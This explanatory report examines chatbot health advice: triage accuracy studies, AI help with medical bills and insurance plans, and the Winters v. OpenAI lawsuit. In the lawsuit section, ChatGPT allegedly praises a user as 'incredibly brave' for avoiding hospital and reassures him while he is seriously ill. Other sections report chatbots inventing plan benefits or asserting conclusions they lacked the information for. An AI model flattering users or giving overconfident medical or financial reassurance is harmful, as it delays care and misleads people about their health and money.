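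Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants given the brain bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine and advised resting in a dark, quiet room. Science News notes that following this advice might kill the patient.

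It seems unfair to call this user error. Most people don't know that a headache's sudden onset is a warning sign of a brain bleed, so they have no reason to mention it, but a doctor would ask about it.

### What the chatbot asks

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first message and a problem a clinician could work with. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnoses for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

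Four cases tested whether chatbots do this work. Each case begins with short, misspelled messages and reveals the danger later. In July 2026, each was run on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

One of the patients reported throwing up and suspected food poisoning. The first replies from all three models contained home care advice and lists of warning signs, but no questions about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. The patient later mentioned having diabetes, skipping an insulin injection and breathing strangely. These are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes acid build up in the blood, and it can be fatal within days or less. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three models' replies identified the danger and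 advised more urgent care.

But a patient may not mention having diabetes. In a repeat of the case, another language model played the patient and revealed medical details only in answer to questions. The diabetes came up in one of three conversations before the script made the patient reveal it. With a short instruction to ask questions before advising, the models no longer gave advice in any of their 12 first replies. They still did not find the diabetes in any of the three conversations with that instruction.

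Four cases and one run per model can show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) studied it on a much larger scale in *CARE-BENCH*. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and online consultations, and split each case into stages, with the patient revealing more at each one. At each stage, the right response is to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent visit or recommend urgent care. They evaluated 11 models on 269 stages held back for testing.

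The models asked for more information in only 19.0% of the cases where that was the right response. Adding a brief instruction to be safe and focus on what to do next raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was recommending a non-urgent doctor's visit too early, which is fairly safe but costs the patient money.

The 19.0% may leave out some answers that contained questions. Another model gave each answer a single label, so three paragraphs of advice followed by a question could count as advice. The test also limited answers to about 225 words, which may have cut off some questions at the end. In the four-case study, 8 of 12 first replies asked at least three useful questions, though most of them gave advice first. Current chatbots often ask questions, but they tend to ask too late and sometimes miss the most important one.

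Interviewing users before suggesting causes also improved chatbots' accuracy with real people. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their own symptoms with one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible causes, and their accuracy was on average 27.6% higher. It made little difference whether the chatbot followed a doctor's standard questions or chose its own.

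Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, tried a stricter approach. Their chatbot picks one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts and takes the patient through its yes-or-no questions. In simulated conversations, it picked the right flowchart 84.7% of the time and handled 99.1% of the patients' replies correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting everything right on a flowchart with eight questions would be about 79% (0.847 × 0.991⁸). Simulated patients are also a weak test, since Bean and colleagues found that simulations could not predict where conversations with real people would go wrong.

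### What the chatbot advises

The best-known test of chatbot triage is of ChatGPT Health, the health feature that OpenAI introduced in January 2026. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, published the test in *Nature Medicine* the following month. They wrote 60 patient cases covering 21 medical specialties, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Three doctors decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, which produced 960 responses. The versions differed in details such as the patient's race or gender, whether the patient had insurance or transport, and whether someone played the symptoms down.

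ChatGPT Health had to recommend monitoring the problem at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. Pulse reports that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies and judged only 35% of non-urgent cases correctly. It over-triaged the other 65%, since monitoring at home was the least urgent option. In the emergencies it missed, it told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one asthma case, its explanation listed early signs of respiratory failure, but it advised the patient to wait.

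The chatbot's advice in borderline cases was also much more likely to change when friends or relatives in a vignette played the symptoms down, usually towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). If the advice would otherwise have changed in 5% of cases, that ratio would raise the figure to 38%, with an interval of 16% to 66%. The estimate is imprecise, but the effect is probably large. It matters because people commonly put off seeking care when a husband or wife says "it's nothing".

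The researchers also found that alerts directing people to a suicide crisis line appeared less reliably when the person described a specific plan than in some lower-risk cases.

OpenAI told Pulse that it welcomed independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. OpenAI has a commercial interest in disputing the study, but researchers at Macquarie University in Australia also found substantial problems with the 52% figure.

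*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the study's published data. Only 4 of the 60 vignettes had "emergency department now" as the single correct answer, and they covered just two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis. Each vignette had 16 variations, which produced 64 responses. In 33 of these (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than was needed. It did so in 28 of the 32 asthma responses (88%) but only 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis responses (16%), so a different choice of emergencies could have given a very different headline figure. Mount Sinai says the chatbot did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but those evidently did not count towards the 52%.

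The asthma cases are also debatable. The patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and a doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient had to go to an emergency department at once.

The original test required ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D and barred it from asking questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of all 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer.

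| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original test | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The last row is the closest to ordinary use, and its 50% is almost the same as the original result, but the answers were better than that score. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones (a sign of acid build-up), to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. This advice was scored as "within 24 to 48 hours" because only the main recommendation counted. The reviewing doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe.

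Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the emergency rate depends heavily on the test's format. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe. A conditional answer leaves the patient to take the reading, understand it and act, and a tired or frightened person may do none of these things. The retest also used the underlying models rather than ChatGPT Health itself. ChatGPT Health had missed one of the four emergency vignettes in their basic versions, but four cases are too few to show whether it was better or worse than the newer models.

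Other tests from 2026, which covered a mix of older and newer models, mostly found fewer missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and that 97.1% of their mistakes were too cautious. These results are close to a best case because the messages contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, far more than most people would type into a phone.

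*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its responses to high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%, based on 50 responses per model. Over-triage was rare, at 5% to 7% of all responses, so the excessive caution seen in ChatGPT Health does not appear in every test.

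CARE-BENCH accepts same-day care as a correct answer in urgent cases, which avoids the dispute over whether "today" is urgent enough. Even so, the median model missed 20% of these cases without special instructions. GPT-5.5 missed 16% and Claude Opus 4.7 missed 20%. HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialised medical model that few patients are likely to use, did worst, missing 86%. GPT-5.5 also recommended professional care in 43% of the cases where the right response was to suggest self-care or ask a question. The brief instruction made GPT-5.5 more cautious, cutting its missed urgent cases to 10% but raising its unnecessary recommendations to 57%.

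### What people take from the answer

A good recommendation is no use if the reader doesn't find it. CARE-BENCH describes a test on 20 May 2026 in which ChatGPT was given a message from someone who said they felt dizzy and asked what to do. The reply began with advice to sit or lie down and sip water, then listed more than a dozen symptoms that would call for an ambulance, followed by some harmless causes and several questions. Each part is reasonable, but the reader is left with instructions to look after themselves, call 911 and answer some questions. Someone who felt dizzy might stop reading after the opening advice and miss the emergency symptoms.

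The chatbots in the Oxford trial often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants also struggled to tell which was which, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). Some misunderstood or ignored the advice, Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports. Some also rejected correct diagnoses.

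People without medical training are also poor judges of the quality of an answer. In an experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The doctors saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. On average, lay people found the ChatGPT answers that doctors considered more accurate and complete harder to understand. Ten lay raters with an average age of about 25 are a very small sample, but the result suggests a reason to doubt that trust in an answer is a good sign of its quality. The 82% of eHealth's AI users who said they trusted the advice they got may have been responding to how clear and confident it was.

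Ignoring a chatbot can also protect people from bad advice. Someone whose chest still hurts may go to hospital regardless of the chatbot's advice. The effect of a wrong answer therefore depends partly on how the symptom feels, which no written vignette can reproduce.

### Results with real patients

The most favourable evidence comes from two studies of people discussing their own symptoms, both involving Google. In the Fitbit study, Breda and colleagues compared the chatbot's lists of up to five possible diagnoses with lists that doctors made from the same conversations. Other doctors judged the lists for 517 cases without knowing who had written them. The odds that the list contained the right diagnosis were about 2.6 times as high for the chatbot as for the doctors. In an automated check across everyone who reported a diagnosis, the chatbot's list included the right one 77.7% of the time.

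The doctors were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they could only read the transcripts and could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. More importantly, the study provides little evidence about people who act without a doctor. The researchers needed a diagnosis to check against, so they used only the 1,228 participants who reported getting one from a healthcare provider. The 12,689 they left out include everyone who followed the chatbot's suggestions and stayed at home. The study also measured only diagnosis, and the Oxford trial showed that a model can be excellent at diagnosis but mediocre at triage.

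Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a Google system called AMIE on 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed each patient by text up to five days before the visit, while a doctor watched and could step in. No supervising doctor had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and independent reviewers found no significant difference between AMIE's treatment plans and the clinic doctors' in safety or appropriateness. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost less.

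This result is encouraging for using AI to prepare for a visit, but clinic staff had already ruled out anyone who needed emergency care, so AMIE had few chances to miss an emergency. Every patient also had an appointment with a doctor. The doctors saw AMIE's list beforehand, which may have swayed some final diagnoses towards it and slightly inflated the 90% figure.

Both Google systems were built to interview patients, but the people in the 15.2% mostly used ordinary chatbots. According to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the free models that lay people were most likely to use for self-diagnosis in October 2026 were GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Both are newer than any model in the results above.

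As of late 2026, leading chatbots probably recognise most emergencies when they get a full description. The tests suggest they under-triage between one in 20 and one in four, depending on the condition and on what counts as urgent enough. With the short, incomplete messages people actually send, the under-triage rate is probably higher, though much less certain.

### What the error rates would mean for 1,000 people

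Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about their symptoms. Of these, 20 have an emergency, 500 need only home care, and the other 480 should see a doctor at some point. These numbers are invented, but it is reasonable to assume that minor complaints far outnumber emergencies. Applying the rates from the Mount Sinai study gives:

$$20 \times 52\% \approx 10 \text{ emergencies wrongly told to wait}$$

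$$500 \times 65\% = 325 \text{ people sent to care they did not need}$$

The chatbot would make about 32 unnecessary referrals for every emergency it missed, almost entirely because far more people don't need a referral than have an emergency. Its error rates in the two groups are fairly similar.

Both results sound worse than they are. The 10 people with emergencies would be told to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which could be disastrous with ketoacidosis but is not advice to stay at home. Some of the 325 would be told only to see a doctor in the next few weeks, and many would get better and never book an appointment.

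The number of missed emergencies also depends heavily on which test supplies the rate.

| Test | Share of emergencies or urgent cases under-triaged | Missed out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Health, Mount Sinai | 52% | 10 |
| Six newer models answering in free text, Fraile Navarro and colleagues | 50% | 10 |
| Median of 11 models, CARE-BENCH | 20% | 4 |
| The same six newer models in the original format, Fraile Navarro and colleagues | 17% | 3 |
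| Three chatbots on high-risk breathing problems | 8–22% | 2–4 |
| 15 chatbots on psychiatric emergencies, Weilnhammer and colleagues | 5.5% | 1 |

These rates may not hold among real users. People with crushing chest pain or a paralysed arm often call an ambulance without asking a chatbot. The emergencies that reach a chatbot may therefore be subtler and harder to recognise, which would raise the real error rate. People also leave out details, which would raise it further. For example, a patient with ketoacidosis may say only that they keep throwing up, without mentioning the diabetes that a test vignette would state.

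Other differences would make the rate lower for real users. Most of these tests score a single reply, but a real patient can write back an hour later to say that the pain is worse, and chatbots usually respond well to new warning signs. Symptoms that turn out to be serious also often get worse, so patients can change their minds without the chatbot's help. It is hard to say which effects are larger, so the Mount Sinai rate could be too high or too low for real users.

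The example also seems to conflict with eHealth's survey, in which AI advice led slightly more people away from care than towards it. If chatbots needlessly send 325 people to a doctor and wrongly delay care for only 10, the survey should show a strong push towards care. The conflict may be partly because eHealth counted only changes of plan. If someone already planned to see a doctor about a mild rash and a chatbot recommends the visit, a test counts that as over-triage, but the survey records no change.

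The harm done by wrong answers also depends on what the same 20 people with emergencies would have done without a chatbot. Some would have called a doctor or gone straight to hospital, and a falsely reassuring answer would leave them worse off. Others would have searched online or waited. In the Oxford trial, people who used those other sources were no worse than chatbot users at choosing the right level of care, but not clearly better. If 8 of the 20 would have waited anyway, a chatbot that wrongly delays 10 adds two delayed emergencies per 1,000 people, while one that wrongly delays 4 prevents four.

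## Acting on AI advice about medical bills and insurance plans

In Insuranceopedia's survey, 9% of respondents (roughly 113 people) had paid, disputed or ignored a medical bill on a chatbot's advice, and 8.9% (111 people) had chosen or changed a health plan on such advice. Some people may be in both groups.

Both figures are well below the 15.2% for treatment, but people may have had fewer chances to act on advice about bills and plans. A new symptom can appear in any week, while most people choose a plan once a year and some employers offer only one. Someone who received no medical bills could not have acted on advice about one. The lower figures therefore don't show that people are more careful with money than with their health.

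Like the treatment question, the bill question counts opposite actions together. It includes a person who pays $400 because the charge looks right according to ChatGPT, a person who disputes the charge, and a person who ignores the bill. Disputing a bill takes little except time, while ignoring a valid one can lead to debt collection. The 9% also doesn't measure acting on AI advice alone, because anyone who disputed a bill must have contacted the hospital or the insurer.

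Young adults were the most likely to act on advice about a bill. Among respondents aged 18 to 24, 18% had done so, and the Daily Caller News Foundation reports a figure of about 15% for those aged 25 to 34. Since the overall figure was 9%, respondents aged 35 and over must have averaged only 5% or 6%, assuming an ordinary mix of ages. If 200 respondents were under 25, their rate was about 11 points higher than everyone else's, roughly twice the margin of error for that gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

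The pattern is still odd, since young adults tend to need less care and many stay on a parent's plan until they turn 26. Careless survey answers may explain part of it.

More people use chatbots to understand their insurance than to act on it. TechTarget reports that in the same survey, a fifth of respondents used AI to understand a bill or an insurer's statement, and another fifth used it to learn what their plan covers. About 28% found chatbots easier to contact than their insurer, and 30% thought AI explained things better than the insurer's representatives.

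People also seem to trust AI more about insurance than about medicine. eHealth found in May that 91% of insured adults who had used AI to understand health insurance trusted the information, including 42% who trusted it completely. For medical advice, the figures were 82% and 29%. But many people would struggle to notice a mistake, since only 17% of eHealth's respondents could correctly define five basic insurance terms.

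### What a chatbot can do with a bill

A hospital's first bill may list only broad categories, such as "pharmacy" or "laboratory". The patient can ask for an itemised bill, which lists each service with its billing code, and paste it into a chatbot. The chatbot can then explain the codes in plain language, look for duplicate charges, and draft a letter to the billing department.

Insured patients can also check a hospital bill against their explanation of benefits. KFF's *Navigating the Maze* defines this as a written statement of what the plan will cover and what the patient must pay, and notes that it is not a bill. If the hospital asks for $900 and the statement lists the patient's share as $300, the patient has good reason to question the difference before paying. A language model can quickly compare two long documents line by line, which is tedious for a person to do.

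If an insurer refuses to pay, a chatbot can search the policy for the relevant rule and draft an appeal. *AI vs. AI* (Vollers, 2025) reports that companies and nonprofits also offer AI tools built for this. Open Minds' *More Than 5% Of All ChatGPT Messages Globally Are About Health Care* cites an OpenAI estimate that ChatGPT receives nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance in the United States, including questions about claims, billing and plan comparisons.

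Fox News' *$163K in fake medical bill charges, AI uncovers it for you* suggests asking a chatbot to flag any "duplicate or suspicious charges" and tells readers that it will probably find errors. A chatbot given that request tends to flag charges even when the bill is correct. Experts have warned that AI can misclassify charges, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Uncover Hidden Medical Bill Discounts for Patients* (2026).

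### Disputes that succeeded and disputes that failed

Jackie Davalos went to an emergency room in Washington after falling down stairs. Two years later, a collection agency told her she owed the hospital $22,604. She said she had never received a bill, and the hospital had wrongly recorded her as uninsured. She and her partner, Walter Kerr, first complained without a chatbot and got only a medication charge removed, according to *Patients are using chatbots to fight medical bills, with mixed results*, a New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald.

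In July 2025, Kerr uploaded her records to Claude, which suggested that the hospital might have broken rules on debt and insurance. Kerr used many of Claude's arguments in a letter to executives, and the hospital soon waived the whole bill.

Claude's legal analysis was partly wrong. Ariel Levinson-Waldman, who runs a legal aid centre, reviewed a summary of the dispute and found that some of the rules Claude cited apply to insurers or outside debt collectors, not hospitals. The hospital said it dropped the debt after learning of updated information, and it acknowledged a clerical error at admission. Claude may have helped mainly by persuading Kerr to keep disputing the debt and to write to someone senior enough to look at the file again.

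In a larger case, a family used Claude to check a $195,628 bill for four hours of emergency care after a relative's fatal heart attack. Claude flagged duplicate charges and inpatient services billed for a patient the hospital had never admitted. Business Today's *Claude AI helps US family slash $195,000 hospital bill to $33,000* reports that after several rounds of discussion, the hospital revised some charges, reclassified some procedures, and reduced the balance to about $33,000. Hospitals can lower valid charges in negotiation, so the reduction doesn't show that the whole difference was "fake" charges, as Fox News calls it.

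Michelle Maziar got less help from ChatGPT. Her insurer, Anthem, agreed in March 2023 to cover fertility services it had initially refused, but by July 2025 it still had not sent the $3,140 it owed her. When she asked ChatGPT for help that month, most of its suggestions were to contact her state's insurance commissioner or do things she had already tried. She gave up for a while. Anthem has since paid in full and blamed the delay on an error.

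Maziar later repeated the question for the newspaper, and Nicole Broadhurst, a professional patient advocate, reviewed the conversation. Broadhurst agreed with much of the advice but noticed that ChatGPT had not asked who oversaw the plan. Maziar's former employer, the city of Atlanta, was self-insured, meaning it paid claims from its own money and hired an insurer to process them, so contacting the state commissioner would not have helped. Chatbots make the same kind of mistake when they give advice about symptoms before asking about diabetes.

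ChatGPT also didn't help Joel Bachar when he asked it in late 2024 why his plan covered so little of an MRI scan, and he paid the $1,170 balance. In a recent repeat of the conversation, ChatGPT suggested asking for a discount, but it also said the plan had applied his benefits correctly, which it didn't have enough information to determine. His insurer says the claim was processed correctly, so ChatGPT may have been right by luck.

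A handful of cases can't show how often people who use chatbots win billing disputes, and large successes are more likely to make the news. Kerr later helped other people use chatbots to contest bills, and some gave up and others were still waiting for an answer.

### Where wrong advice costs money

A false claim in a dispute letter often does little damage because the hospital can check it and refuse, but the same claim costs the patient much more if it persuades them to ignore a valid bill. Davalos's debt reached a collection agency before she knew about it, which shows that a bill can go to collections without any response from the patient.

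Advice not to appeal can also be costly. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), a collection of legal and medical texts for training and testing AI on insurance questions, warns that a model could wrongly convince a patient that an appeal is hopeless. Insurers accept appeals only for a limited time, so a patient who learns of the mistake later may have lost the right to challenge the decision. The error is hard to detect because the patient pays and has no reason to investigate.

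Chatbots may also leave out the most useful option, charity care, which many hospitals offer to reduce or cancel bills for patients who qualify. *Chatbots haven't totally nailed fighting medical bills* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the founder of Dollar For, an organisation that helps patients apply for charity care, found that ChatGPT played it down. Patients often don't hear about such help elsewhere either. In a survey for the payment company PayZen, only 18% had learned about financial assistance before their visit, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare affordability crisis sparks calls for better billing communication*.

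AI advice is also weak on prices. A chatbot can estimate what a scan usually costs in an area, but the patient's bill depends on the hospital's contract with the insurer and on how much of the deductible the patient has met. ValuePenguin's *How To Use AI To Take Control of Your Health Insurance* warns that patients who fully trust such an estimate could face a large bill if it is wrong.

Uploading a bill also carries a privacy risk. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals and insurers but not to chatbot companies, and a court can order the disclosure of what someone typed. Davenport advises leaving names and Social Security numbers out of prompts.

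### Choosing a health plan

On 7–9 October, just before the enrolment season for 2027, eHealth surveyed more than 1,000 Americans and found that 48% had used an AI tool to review health insurance options (Casolo, 2026, *Almost half of Americans use AI to review health plans*). In May, 34% of insured adults told eHealth they used AI to understand how insurance works. Use may have grown, but eHealth asked different groups different questions, and its polls tend to show higher AI use than other polls do.

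Reviewing a plan with AI is much more common than acting on the result. The 48% is more than five times Insuranceopedia's 8.9%, partly because people tend to keep the plan they have. TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to shop for health plans during ACA open enrollment* reports from the same eHealth survey that 71% of consumers enrol in the same plan year after year. If both percentages describe all respondents, at least 19% had reviewed plans with AI and still usually kept their existing one (48 + 71 − 100). Some may have stayed because a chatbot told them to, and they would probably not have counted in Insuranceopedia's question about choosing or changing a plan.

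A sensible choice depends on at least five things, and a chatbot may lack current information on each of them.

| What to compare | What it means | What a chatbot may lack or get wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premium | The monthly price of the plan | Next year's price, or the person's county, age and subsidy |
| Deductible | What the patient pays before the plan covers most services | Next year's amount |
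| Out-of-pocket limit | The most the patient pays in a year for covered care | Next year's limit, or a separate limit for care outside the network |
| Network | The doctors and hospitals that have contracts with the plan | Recent departures |
| Drug list | The medicines the plan covers, and at what price | Next year's list, or the person's own prescriptions and doses |

The plan with the lowest premium can easily be the most expensive. For someone who stays in the network, the cost of a year is:

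$$\text{yearly cost} = 12 \times \text{premium} + \text{payments for care, up to the limit}$$

Suppose one plan costs $250 a month with an $8,000 out-of-pocket limit, and another costs $400 a month with a $3,000 limit. In a year without any care, the first costs $3,000 and the second $4,800. In a year of serious illness, they cost $11,000 and $7,800. A chatbot can do this arithmetic, but its answer is only as accurate as the prices it has and what the person says about their health.

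Those prices change every year. For people who stay in their current Medicare drug plan, the average monthly premium will rise from $34 to $51 in 2027, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare Open Enrollment*. Doctors and hospitals can also leave a network during the year, when members generally can't switch plans, according to *Medicare Open Enrollment Starts Tomorrow* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

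Even the enrolment deadline is easy to get wrong. Revell's *Health insurance open enrollment* (2026) gives 15 December for the marketplaces, while Casolo gives 15 January. California's own marketplace stays open until 31 January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Where to Get Free, Unbiased Help With Medicare*. A chatbot that relied on the wrong article could cause someone to miss the deadline.

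David Bynon, a Medicare data researcher, spent two months testing AI answers about plans in Yuma County, Arizona. World Journal's *向AI諮詢醫療保險計畫 小心這5種錯誤* lists five errors he found:

- quoting 2026 costs for 2027 plans
- treating "Medicare plans" as if the term meant only Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare
- listing plans in counties where they are not sold
- inventing benefits
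- losing track of the person's circumstances between working out what they need and recommending a next step

In one test, the imaginary patient was about to turn 65, had diabetes and qualified for both Medicare and Medicaid. The AI correctly identified a type of plan designed for people with both, then sent the patient to a page of standard Medicare Advantage plans. The plans on the page were real, which made the mistake harder to notice. Bynon manages Medicare.org, which competes with AI answers for readers. The article gives no error rates, so his list shows what can go wrong but not how often.

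Giving the chatbot the right documents should prevent some of these errors. Komando (2026), in *Your health plan renews with new rules for 2027*, recommends having AI read a person's own plan documents and flag changes to prices, drugs and the network. Medicare insurers send members a notice of such changes every autumn, but it covers only their current plan, so they still need reliable information about the alternatives.

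### Which mistakes people can correct

People can recover the money they lose to most mistakes about bills and plans, or at least stop losing more. The hospital cancelled Davalos's bill two years after her visit, and Maziar got her $3,140 about three years late. Someone who picks the wrong Medicare Advantage plan can switch between 1 January and 31 March. The amounts can still be large. eHealth's *Open Enrollment Recap* (2026) estimates that customers who compared Medicare Advantage plans could save an average of $1,676 a year, though eHealth has an interest in getting people to shop around.

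Delayed treatment can do harm that a refund can't repair. WCBI's *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) covers a lawsuit in which a man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking care before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. Insurance mistakes that severe are much rarer, so the 15.2% deserves more concern than the two money figures, even though it includes people who sought care sooner.

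But some insurance mistakes have lasting effects. People who sign up late for Medicare Part B, which covers doctor visits, may pay 10% more for every full year they waited, according to eHealth's *Americans are Confident They Understand Medicare but the Data Suggests Otherwise* (2026). AARP's *How to Avoid 10 Common Medicare Mistakes* warns that some Medicare penalties are lifelong. Insurers may also refuse to sell supplementary cover to late applicants, or charge them more.

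Losing insurance can also become a medical problem. KFF Health News' *Thousands of Medicare Beneficiaries Thought Their Drug Plan Was Free* reports that Jude Pare, a 77-year-old in Minnesota, lost his Medicare drug plan over $28.80 in unpaid premiums because he didn't know that his free plan had started charging. He could not get new coverage until 2027, and his blood thinner costs about $1,800 for 90 days even with a discount coupon. A chatbot that quoted last year's $0 premium could leave someone in the same position, though no chatbot was involved in Pare's case.

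## Recorded harm, reported benefit and legal responsibility

More people say AI has helped their health than say it has given them unsafe advice. Raynes and Maese report that among people who had used AI for health information, 22% told Gallup it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. Among recent users, 11% had received advice they believed was unsafe.

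These figures record users' own judgments, and each has a limitation. The 11% noticed that something was wrong, so most of them presumably didn't follow the advice. Bad advice is more dangerous when it sounds right, but people who believed it would have answered no, and any who died could not be surveyed. The 19% may be too high, because a patient who skips a scan can't know that it would have found nothing. The 22% is easier to believe, since a doctor often confirms the problem later, but some of those people would have seen a doctor that week anyway.

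To measure the rate of harm, researchers would need to know which patients had consulted a chatbot, what it told them, and how similar patients fared without one. Ordinary medical notes are a poor source for this. In the first lawsuit described below, the patient's occupational therapists named ChatGPT, but a doctor wrote that he had "self-diagnosed from the internet", so a search of hospital records for "ChatGPT" would miss the doctor's note. Poison centres probably face the same difficulty, because they rely on callers to mention where the advice came from.

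Lawsuits contain far more detail than surveys, including the chatbot's exact words, and they show how advice can go wrong. But they don't show how often it does, because lawyers choose cases with severe injuries and striking transcripts.

### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 July 2026. Most of what follows comes from his lawyers' filing, Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* (2026), which gives only his side.

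Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that several doctors had dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he received two diagnoses, bacterial overgrowth in the small intestine and chronic prostatitis. That June he began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, mostly for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. When he asked in October why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and told him to consult a healthcare provider. By March 2025 it was giving him a schedule of supplement doses for morning, midday and evening. His lawyers say its reminders to see a professional became rarer as he used it more.

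On 4 June 2025, Winters had a dizzy spell at home. Four days later, a worse one forced him to stop mid-sermon. Emergency medical staff examined him and said his condition appeared stable. ChatGPT allegedly attributed the dizziness to dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend".

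He took leave from work and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner. On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and crawled to the bathroom. Lying on the floor afterwards, he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing how far he was from his chair, and it explained how to scoot back. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". It also allegedly told him that his condition would be serious only after eight to ten more episodes.

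ChatGPT told Winters that a tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. Hours later, on the morning of 13 July, he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. Doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism, in which clots block the arteries of the lungs. He survived but needed inpatient rehabilitation, and he says he lost his career and his home.

His doctors' findings, as the complaint reports them, support part of this story. They doubted the dysautonomia diagnosis and concluded that the embolism had developed because he moved so little. They also thought that a series of smaller embolisms might have caused the earlier symptoms. If resting caused the first clots, the chatbot's advice helped to create the illness. But if small clots were already making him dizzy on 4 June, before ChatGPT told him to stay in the recliner, its failure was to keep him from getting a diagnosis. Both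 explanations may be partly true, since weeks of rest could have made existing clots worse. Winters emphasises the missed diagnosis, saying in a statement quoted by Legal Newsline that he had had serious symptoms of an embolism for six weeks.

OpenAI could dispute either version. The emergency staff didn't identify a clot on 8 June, although a check at a church is much less thorough than a hospital scan. Winters also felt faint whenever he moved around his home, so he might have stayed in the recliner even without any advice. His case looks strongest from 10 June on, because almost any doctor would have wanted to examine a man who could not walk to the bathroom.

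OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. He also told CBS News that it was misguided to blame chatbots alone for mishaps in a person's own care.

The suit makes eight claims, which the table groups into six.

| Claim | What Winters alleges | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict product liability, for design and for warnings | ChatGPT was defective, and its notice that it "can make mistakes" was inadequate | The court must accept that ChatGPT is a product |
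| Negligence, for design and for warnings | OpenAI did not take reasonable care | Winters must show that the advice was a substantial factor in his injury |
| Negligence based on broken statutes | OpenAI practised medicine without a licence | A company that supplies software may not be "practising" anything |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and capable of giving medical advice | This claim seeks restitution and court orders rather than injury damages |
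| Negligent undertaking, against Altman alone | He took over safety work before GPT-4o's release and cut it short | He must link the rushed testing to this particular failure |
| Invasion of privacy | ChatGPT interfered with his freedom of thought | Winters volunteered the information, and the theory is unusual |

Parts of the complaint seem to come from earlier suits about deaths and delusions. It relies on statutes for claims on behalf of people who have died, though Winters is alive, and it argues that consumers wouldn't expect a chatbot to encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions". The lawyers can correct these slips, which suggest that they adapted a legal theory built for a different kind of harm.

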